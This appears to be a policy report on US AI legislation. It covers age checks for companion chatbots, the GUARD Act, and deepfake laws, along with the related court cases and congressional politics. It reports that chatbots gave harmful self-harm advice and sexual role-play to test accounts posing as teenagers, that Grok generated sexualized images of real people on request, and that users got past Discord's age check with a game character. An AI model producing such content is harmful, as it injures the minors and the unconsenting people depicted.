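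Accuracy also varies with a person's sex and birthplace. In *FATE*, an April 2025 presentation, Hanaoka reported that age estimates were off by an average of 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Face-based age checks will therefore inconvenience some groups more than others.

With errors this large, software cannot reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Companies can therefore set a "challenge age" well above the legal one, as many shops do when they sell alcohol. If the challenge age is 25, the software accepts anyone who looks at least 25 and requires more proof from everyone else. This keeps out most minors, but many young adults also have to prove their age.

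Australia's trial examined more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, mainly to see whether the country could enforce online age limits. It found age checks "practical and achievable," according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. But it also found that face estimates are less certain in a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, Biometric Update reported. This finding agrees with NIST's results.

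The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, reanalyzed the trial's data and said that one of the recommended systems would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as older than 16. A privacy advocate on the trial's advisory board resigned over its preliminary claims, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*. If the reanalysis is right, inclusion in a government trial does not guarantee a product's quality, and regulators should look at each product's results separately.

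### A million adults and 100,000 minors

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users aged 14 to 17, half of them boys and half girls. It estimates age from users' faces and has a challenge age of 25, so it stops anyone who appears younger than 25 or asks them for more proof. In NIST's tests, one Cognitec product wrongly judged 0.5% of boys and 1.4% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be at least 25. At those rates, the app would let in 250 boys and 700 girls and challenge the other 99,050 minors.

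The number of adults the software stops depends mostly on their ages. If 250,000 of the million are under 25, it would ask roughly that many for more proof of age. It would pass a few people in their early twenties who look older and stop a similar number in their late twenties who look younger.

The company could raise the challenge age to 28. Cognitec's error rates then fall to 0.1% for boys and 0.3% for girls, so only 200 minors would get in. But if the app has 100,000 users aged 25 to 27, it would also have to ask most of them for proof of age, or about 130 more adults for each additional minor it kept out.

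NIST also publishes error rates for adults. In May 2026, software from the security company Entrust wrongly rejected 6% of women, the lowest rate so far, and 12.8% of men, the second-lowest, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Among a million adults, half of them women, those rates would mean 94,000 wrongly rejected. But NIST (2026) defines the rate for people of a particular age, so the number would be higher for an app with many young users and lower for one with mostly middle-aged users.

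Real users would also try to cheat. NIST's tests did not cover disguises or makeup, and Hanaoka said a working system usually needs a way to detect fakes. In July 2025, British users got past a face check on the chat service Discord by showing a character from a video game. A teenager could also ask an older friend to take the selfie.

### What is known about harm to minors

In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once. About a third of those users said a companion had said or done something that made them uncomfortable. The survey is good evidence of how common companions are, but discomfort does not necessarily mean lasting harm.

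Testers have shown that safeguards fail. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and sent ChatGPT 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They repeated the prompts to collect 1,200 responses and judged 53% of them harmful. Common Sense Media reported in *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose* that companions in its own tests could engage children in sexual role-play and give advice that encouraged violence or self-harm. The testers were looking for failures, so their results do not measure how often an ordinary teenager would see such answers.

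A Reuters investigation found that Meta's internal policies had allowed its chatbot to have "sensual" conversations with minors, according to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from the New York University research center CSMaP. Meta later removed the passages permitting romantic interactions with children, *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports.

It is much less clear whether companions make young people lonelier or more depressed. In a 2025 experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. The experiment also included no minors, and one that deliberately exposed them to a suspected harm would be hard to justify.

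In a 2025 study, McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 93% called the advice at least somewhat helpful. Their opinion does not show that the advice was sound, but a ban would take away something many of them value. ITIF makes a similar point about companions that act as tutors or coaches.

The most serious claims come from bereaved parents, some of whom joined Senator Josh Hawley when he introduced the bill (Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Megan Garcia of Florida alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that a Character.AI companion contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no court decided whether her claim was true. The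 parents of a 16-year-old Californian have made similar allegations about ChatGPT, and OpenAI denies responsibility. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

Chat records in such cases can show what a chatbot told a child in crisis, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. The evidence is strong enough to require chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users and to keep sexual role-play away from minors, because testers have seen both safeguards fail. It is weaker support for banning all companion chatbots for minors, including one that helps a shy 17-year-old practice conversation.

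### Would everyone need a digital ID?

The GUARD Act would not create a national ID or require everyone to use one, although critics say that age checks on chatbots would amount to a digital ID for everyone. Adults would need to prove their age only if they used a companion chatbot, and they could choose a company that accepts a face estimate or a bank's confirmation.

The criticism applied much more strongly to the original version, which would have covered ordinary chatbots. EFF warned that the GUARD Act could force many AI companies to collect sensitive identity data, even for customer-service bots and search assistants. The committee's changes address much of this concern. But if courts read "emotional interaction" broadly enough to cover ChatGPT and its competitors, hundreds of millions of people could still have to prove their age.

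Face estimates also lead to requests for identity documents, perhaps more often than supporters expect. In the companion app example, about a quarter of the adults would need further proof of age, most obviously a document. Sydney Saubestre, an analyst quoted in New America's *Tech Companies Want to Rein in Chatbots Before Congress Does* (2025), said that no commercially reasonable method could tell adults from minors without collecting sensitive personal data, and that repeated checks would give thieves more chances to steal it.

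In October 2025 Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a customer-service contractor that handled disputes about age. Some companies in the Australian trial were building tools that would let police and regulators retrace how a person had proved their age. Biometric Update reported that this could lead to unnecessary data collection.

The GUARD Act would let companies collect only the data they need to check ages, require them to encrypt it and forbid them to sell or share it. But it would let them keep the data for as long as they reasonably need it to "maintain compliance." A company worried about an investigation could keep copies of passports for years to prove that it had checked them. A better rule would require companies to delete each document within hours and keep only the date, method and result of the check.

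A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof lets people with a digital driver's license on their phone prove that they are over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. Google added this to its digital wallet in 2025. Companies that check ages would then have much less personal data to leak. But people without a recent phone or a government ID would still need another way to prove their age, and the first to lose access would probably include poor and elderly adults.

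### What the Supreme Court has allowed

Americans have a constitutional right to speak anonymously, and for years the Supreme Court was skeptical of age checks online. It changed course in June 2025, when it ruled six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors.

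The decision depended on how closely judges should examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, a government must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass because a law need only serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, so it may also check ages, and that doing so burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdened speech that adults have a right to see and should have had to pass strict scrutiny.

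Congress could rely on the same reasoning to require age checks for chatbots that offer sexual role-play. That reasoning would give much less support to age checks for companion chatbots that talk about school and friendship, because minors have a right to most speech that is not sexual. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that the state could keep from children.

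Supporters of the GUARD Act could reuse two arguments for AI licenses: that a chatbot's words may not be protected speech, and that the law targets what a product does, not its ideas. If a court rejected both arguments and applied strict scrutiny, the ban on companions for all minors would be hard to defend, because parental controls are an obvious, less restrictive alternative. Letting minors use companions with a parent's permission would make the bill easier to defend.

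In August 2025, after *Paxton*, the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* still lists age assurance among unresolved legal questions. The GUARD Act's drafters seem to have anticipated a challenge. If a court struck down the ban, the rest of the bill, including the duty to tell users that a chatbot is not human, would remain in force.

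### What states and companies already do

States have moved faster than Congress. By August 2026, state legislators had proposed nearly 100 chatbot bills, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. But the law does not require age checks, so a company that avoids learning its users' ages has fewer duties.

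Colorado, Rutinel's home state, went further in 2026. Its new law requires companies to use "reasonable methods" to estimate a user's age, CBS News reported. Chatbots may not offer minors points or rewards for using them more, and companies must take steps to prevent sexual conversations with minors. If children under 13 can use the chatbot, the company must offer parental controls, according to Capitol Releases. Minors can still use chatbots under these limits, so mistaking an adult for a 16-year-old restricts what the chatbot will do but does less harm than it would under the GUARD Act.

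The GUARD Act would leave state laws in force if they protect users at least as well as it does. McQue found that Google was helping to write state chatbot rules while seeking exemptions for some of its products.

ITIF suggests a simpler system in which parents mark a device as a child's and apps treat everyone else as an adult, so adults would not have to prove their age. But a teenager with an unmarked phone would get full access, so the system would work best for younger children, whose parents usually set up their devices.

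The largest companies have begun checking ages without a federal law requiring it. OpenAI started predicting ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026 from clues such as how long an account has existed and when its owner uses it. If the system estimates a user is a minor, it applies stricter content rules, and an adult can correct a mistake by taking a selfie or showing ID. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* pointed out that such checks give a platform a lot of sensitive information, though OpenAI says it deletes the data.

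Character.AI went further and ended open-ended conversations for minors on November 25, 2025. It combined its own age estimates with checks by an outside company, Persona, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Meta chose parental controls. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would be able to turn off chats with Meta's AI characters but not with its general assistant, which has built-in protections for teenagers.

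A federal law would therefore change more at smaller companies than at those that have already acted. CSMaP describes a growing market of pornographic chatbots outside the big companies. Some operate abroad and could ignore an American fine. A teenager with a good computer can also run an open-weight model at home without an age check. Congress could reach some of the foreign services by requiring app stores and payment companies to stop dealing with them, but the GUARD Act does not do that.

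## Penalties for deepfakes

Scott Wiener campaigned for national rules on deepfakes. *Tech Policy*, from his campaign, calls for labels on political content made with AI. Wiener also wants to punish "weaponized deepfakes" under civil and criminal law, and to hold platforms responsible for the "amplification of synthetic disinformation." He first shared the proposals with Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, in May.

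Wiener's platform defines none of these terms. "Weaponized" could cover any deepfake published to hurt a person, or only sexual and fraudulent ones. "Amplification" could mean recommending a video to millions of people or just hosting it. "Disinformation" usually means a falsehood spread on purpose, but a website rarely knows who made a video or why. Wiener also doesn't say who could sue or how large the penalties would be.

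He says that Congress has passed "one narrow deepfake law." That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers only sexual images, so most of what he proposes would be new.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the act, which passed the House 409–2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or fake. A fake counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

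- the publisher intended harm or caused it;
- the victim had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows;
- the image does not concern a matter of public interest.

When the victim is a minor, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

Publishing a deepfake of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor carries up to three. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months if it depicts an adult and up to 30 months if it depicts a minor. Courts must also order restitution to the victim.

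Making a deepfake of an adult is not a crime under the act if the maker never publishes it or threatens to. The act does not define "publish," and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that a court might decide that sending an image to one other person doesn't count.

Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A cropped copy may not count as identical, so a victim might have to file a new request for each version. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules and can seek up to $53,088 per offense, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

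The removal process is easy for victims to use but also easy to abuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that platforms do not have to verify a claim or who made it, that users have no process for getting a post restored, and that the act does not punish knowingly false requests. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is safe from lawsuits, while one that leaves up an unlawful image risks a penalty, so a cautious company will remove almost anything someone complains about. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that removals could affect a broader range of content than the criminal part of the law does. For example, a politician could request the removal of an embarrassing but newsworthy photograph. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself.

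### Enforcement so far

James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone and used AI images to harass his victims, according to the US Department of Justice. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which probably account for most of the sentence, since the maximum for publishing a deepfake is three years.

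In May, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two other men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. Shannon allegedly published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, and Hernandez allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The alleged victims included actresses, singers, political figures and, in Hernandez's case, women who were not public figures.

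By July, Court Watch, a newsletter on the federal courts, had described three successful prosecutions, all of people who had targeted several women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reported that the newsletter doubted the law would do as much about isolated cases, such as a classmate or former boyfriend who targets one person. That doubt is reasonable because federal prosecutors take few small cases. Victims in such cases will depend more on state law, the removal process or a lawsuit.

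Officials have also targeted websites. In September, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg's office seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026). Federal authorities announced their own seizures in June and October. A seizure takes down a whole collection at once, but operators who have kept the files can reopen at another address.

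The FTC first sent warning letters to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and opened a website for complaints, according to an FTC (2026) announcement. It also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

### A right to sue

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly let victims sue. A 2022 law lets people sue over the release of real intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would expressly let victims sue anyone who knowingly made, distributed, solicited or received a sexual deepfake, or possessed one with intent to distribute it, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Victims could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, instead of having to prove how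 much money the image had cost them.

Richard Durbin sponsored the bill in the Senate, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads the effort in the House. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026. The House received it the same day and held it at the desk instead of sending it to a committee, according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. In August, Steptoe's tracker still listed only Senate passage. This bill too will lapse on January 3 unless the House passes it.

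A right to sue helps only if the victim can find the person responsible and that person can pay. Many people who publish deepfakes are anonymous, and some live abroad or are high school students. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* points out that DEFIANCE also doesn't make AI companies liable when customers misuse their tools.

The much broader NO FAKES Act of 2026, introduced by Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, would give everyone control over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, sexual or not. It exempts some uses, including education and genuine news coverage. A person could demand that a platform remove a replica, and the user who posted it could contest the demand. The bill would penalize false claims by either side. Congress could usefully add the right to contest a demand and the penalties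 for false claims to the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The NO FAKES Act would override state laws on digital replicas, except for rights to sue that existed by January 2, 2025. That would help film studios and platforms that operate nationally, but people in states with newer protections could lose them. Reason objects to making platforms liable for hosting replicas. It also cites a warning that penalties of up to $25,000 would fall hardest on small game developers and fan communities. The bill had not moved past introduction by August.

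### Three deepfakes under these laws

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, another Klobuchar bill, would ban distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. As of August, it too had only been introduced. The table shows how the existing law and the three bills apply to three kinds of deepfake.

| Law or bill | Sexual image of a private person | Fake video of a candidate | Obvious parody |
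|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (in force) | Federal prosecutors can charge the publisher; the FTC can act against a platform that ignores a removal request | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| DEFIANCE Act | The victim could sue the maker or distributor | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| NO FAKES Act | The victim could sue | The candidate could sue unless an exemption applied | Probably exempt |
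| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Does not apply | The candidate could sue | Exempt |

**A private person.** Suppose a man runs a photo of his former girlfriend through a nudify app and posts the result on a social network to humiliate her. If she files a valid request, the network must remove the image within 48 hours. Prosecutors could charge him whether or not the network complied. If he sent the image privately to one friend, the charge would be less certain because it is unclear whether "publish" covers that, but she could still sue him under DEFIANCE for distributing it.

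Suppose that two days before an election, an anonymous account posts a fake video of a House candidate accepting a bribe. No federal law deals specifically with this. Election law bars a campaign from fraudulently posing as its opponent, but that rule doesn't cover someone with no tie to a campaign. The candidate could sue for defamation under state law, but the verdict would come long after the vote. More than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes, so any penalty also depends on where the candidate is running.

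Officials can sometimes punish deepfakes under laws written for other purposes. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising where they came from. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The fine was based on caller-ID rules, which would not apply to a video on social media.

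A video of the president as a singing baby is legal now and would stay legal under all three bills. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected even a vicious parody of a public figure because nobody could reasonably take it as fact. A realistic joke is harder to judge. In 2025 Klobuchar found a deepfake of herself making vulgar remarks about a jeans advertisement and called for a legal right to demand the removal of such videos. The magazine *Reason* thought the video was hilarious. The 2025 version of NO FAKES exempted satire and parody, but a platform that received a complaint would have to decide quickly whether the exemption applied.

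### The Grok affair

The largest recent case involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, users of X discovered that they could reply to a photo of a clothed person and tell Grok to undress the person. Grok then posted the altered image in the same thread. At its peak, it was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to analyses cited in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

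The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is more than 11,000 an hour, well above the other estimate of the peak, so the two estimates must have used different counting methods. The center included images of people in underwear and swimsuits and did not establish how many of the people shown were real or had consented. The totals are therefore uncertain, but the number of victims was clearly large.

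Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Union and Britain opened investigations. X eventually restricted the feature. Lau and colleagues reported that no American regulatory agency had officially responded as of February 2, although a class action against xAI had begun. The Senate passed DEFIANCE in response to the affair.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have been only a partial remedy. Its removal requirement would not take effect for another four months, and its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so an image of a woman in a transparent bikini might not qualify. Prosecutors would also have had to decide whether each image was published by the user who requested it or by Grok, which posted it. DEFIANCE would make it easier to sue the user because it covers people who solicit a deepfake, but it might not cover the bikini images either.

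Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law on First Amendment grounds. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt and thinks people should shun nudification apps, called the law "ridiculously overbroad." A law is overbroad if it bans a lot of protected speech along with the speech it can lawfully ban. A narrower law could require companies to take reasonable steps to stop their tools from undressing identifiable people without consent.

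### How common deepfakes are

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in 10 countries for a 2024 study, and 2.2% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. The true figure could be higher, because victims do not always know an image exists. Nudify apps have also become much easier to use since the survey.

Thorn, a group that fights child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. About 6% said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and 13% said they knew someone who had been. If those answers are typical, a high school of 1,000 students would have about 60 victims, and federal prosecutors would not pursue most of their cases.

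Political deepfakes seem to be much rarer, or at least were in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 that Wired had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to avoid government retaliation. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Neither figure covers all of the internet, and convincing video is now far cheaper to make.

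Parodies are harder to count because people disagree about which videos are jokes. Officials who had to apply a parody exemption would have the same problem.

### Whether political deepfakes change beliefs

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed about 5,700 Americans fake scandals involving a politician, as deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of the people who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing. This is a good reason to worry about political lies, but a weaker reason to punish them more severely when they are told with AI.

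In a smaller Dutch experiment with 278 people, Tom Dobber and colleagues made a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic politician seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Viewers thought less of him afterward, but not of his party. Both experiments measured opinions soon after one exposure, so they provide little evidence about how deepfakes affect votes.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it and won with 63% of the vote, which suggests some limits to the harm a deepfake can do. It might have done more damage in a close election if her campaign had noticed it too late.

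Deepfakes can also make people doubt authentic recordings. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. About one in six believed it, but about a third were unsure, and those who were unsure tended to have less trust in news on social media. Politicians could exploit such doubt by calling a real scandal fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that this tactic won politicians some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video.

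The evidence of harm is much stronger for sexual deepfakes than for political ones. A sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, while a political one usually has to fool people to cause harm.

### Section 230 and amplification

Wiener's plan for platforms would conflict with Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a user uploads a fake video that defames a candidate, the candidate can sue the user but usually not the platform. The law does not protect platforms from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

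The 2025 version of NO FAKES used the second exception by declaring itself an intellectual property law. Congress did not specify how the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty fits with Section 230, so according to the Congressional Research Service, a platform could argue that it is still immune if the FTC sues. The FTC would probably reply that Congress would not have created a duty that nobody could enforce. That seems the better argument, but Congress could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence to the law.

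Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. A court in New York ruled in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that it does. A court in Philadelphia ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so a mother could sue over a dangerous challenge it had shown her daughter. Wiener could write the Philadelphia court's approach into federal law. But if recommendations are a platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect them. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression.

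Section 230 should be less help to xAI, because Grok made the images. The law protects a service only for information that someone else provides, and a company that helps create illegal content can lose that protection. xAI could still argue that its users were responsible because they wrote the instructions.

### What courts have said about election deepfakes

Lying is often protected speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. Most of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Governments can still punish lies that cause particular harms, as in fraud and defamation.

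California has already tried much of what Wiener proposes for elections. In 2024, while he was in the state senate, the state passed two laws on materially deceptive election content. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue over such content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws.

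Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel," and struck it down in August 2025. He thought the state could rely on existing laws and on people answering false speech with true speech. AB 2839 allowed labeled parodies, but Kohls said a label of the required size would have filled his whole screen. Mendez also struck down AB 2655 because Section 230 barred the state from making platforms police their users' posts.

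Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. In January 2025 a judge refused to block it, partly because his videos were clearly parodies and the law did not seem to cover them. That decision was based on whether Kohls could sue, so it does not show that the law is constitutional.

Congress could amend Section 230, but it cannot override the First Amendment. A federal ban would be easier to defend if it covered only realistic fakes that the publisher knew were false, and only specific harms such as telling voters the wrong election date. A ban on "synthetic disinformation," Wiener's broader phrase, would probably fail a First Amendment challenge.

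Laws against sexual deepfakes are more likely to survive in court. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those laws protect an identifiable person's privacy and do not require officials to decide what is true in politics. The removal duty is more vulnerable to legal challenge than the criminal offense because lawful images can be removed without a hearing.

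Even for sexual images, First Amendment protection can depend on whether the victim is real. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse at home if they do not show an actual child, Cole reported. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing such images.

Wiener's proposal for labels on political content may be the easiest of his election measures to defend. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for political advertising by an 8–1 vote in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), and Mendez initially left in place a California rule requiring spoken disclosures in audio messages. Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, has introduced a bill that would require a clear notice on political communications with substantial AI-generated content. But a label may not undo a deepfake's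 effect. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, a fake video of someone confessing to a crime still influenced many viewers who had been warned it was fake.

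## What could become law

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously, and Trump signed it. Few of the other proposals have that kind of support. Democrats can hold hearings without Republican help, but a new law will usually need a few Republican votes in the Senate. A law that Trump opposes will need many more, in both chambers.

### How many Republicans each route needs

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
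|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate after debate ends | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These numbers assume that every member votes, every Democrat votes yes and Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs. Each runoff the Democrats win would lower the 30 by one. An override would need votes from about a sixth of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators.

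Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If a bill's sponsors added preemption of state laws to attract Republicans and lost eight Democratic senators as a result, they would need 12 Republicans to end debate.

Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that would not help much with AI bills Trump opposes, because he could still veto them. The Senate's special procedure for budget bills also avoids the 60-vote rule, though Trump could veto those bills too. Democrats could use a budget bill to tax AI companies or pay for government testers, but probably not to create a licensing system, because the procedure excludes measures whose effect on the budget is only incidental.

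Republicans who support a bill may also decline to override a veto of it. In late 2025 Trump vetoed a Colorado water bill that had passed both chambers without recorded opposition. In January 2026 the House voted 248–177 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed.

### Trump's position

On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said only China was happy about it (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). That week he called warnings about the technology a "HOAX" (Colvin, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, 2026).

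His position then shifted a little. On September 29 he said that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of their technology, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). In October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI's risks and told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

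Several Democratic bills also include outside reviews and incident reports. The remaining disagreement is whether the law should require them. Jeffries called Trump's accord "entirely unenforceable," according to *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026). He is mostly right, although the Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that misled its customers about keeping its promises under the accord.

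Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella (2026) suggested in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump might have to reconsider on AI, because it is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects a veto threat to favor limited rules over heavy ones.

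Trump is open to some kinds of government involvement. In June he told reporters that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies, Roll Call reported. Sanders wants the government to take a 50% stake in the largest ones. But Trump was talking mainly about sharing the money, while Sanders also wants voting shares and board seats that would let the government block harmful decisions.

### Hearings, subpoenas and nominations

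From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and sworn testimony. They could ask OpenAI for its records of the July break-in and use what they learn to better define a reportable incident or a loss of control.

If an executive refused to comply, the committee could seek criminal charges, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring them. The Senate can also ask a federal judge to order a private person to comply. In March 2016 it voted 96–0 to seek such an order against Carl Ferrer, the head of the classified-advertising site Backpage, and a judge ordered him to hand over documents that August. An AI company could delay an investigation for months by refusing, though few executives would want the publicity.

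Executives also make useful admissions at hearings. In early December Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, acknowledged to senators that smugglers had taken the company's powerful AI chips to China, the Associated Press reported. Republicans still controlled the Senate, so they too are willing to question the industry in public.

A Senate majority can also reject Trump's nominees, as Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) pointed out. Democrats could refuse to confirm a commerce secretary who won't promise to publish the administration's framework for testing models. But an unconfirmed acting official might then run the department, and a promise at a confirmation hearing is hard to enforce.

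### Spending and defense bills

Congress has to pass spending bills every year to keep the government open, so members often attach other measures to them. Democrats could give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, more money and tell it what to test. They could also forbid the Justice Department to spend money suing states over their AI laws. Congress has imposed a similar limit since December 2014, barring the department from using its budget to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws.

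These spending bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, but vetoing one could shut down much of the government. That gives Democrats some leverage, but they would probably use most of it on health care, and voters might blame them for a shutdown over AI.

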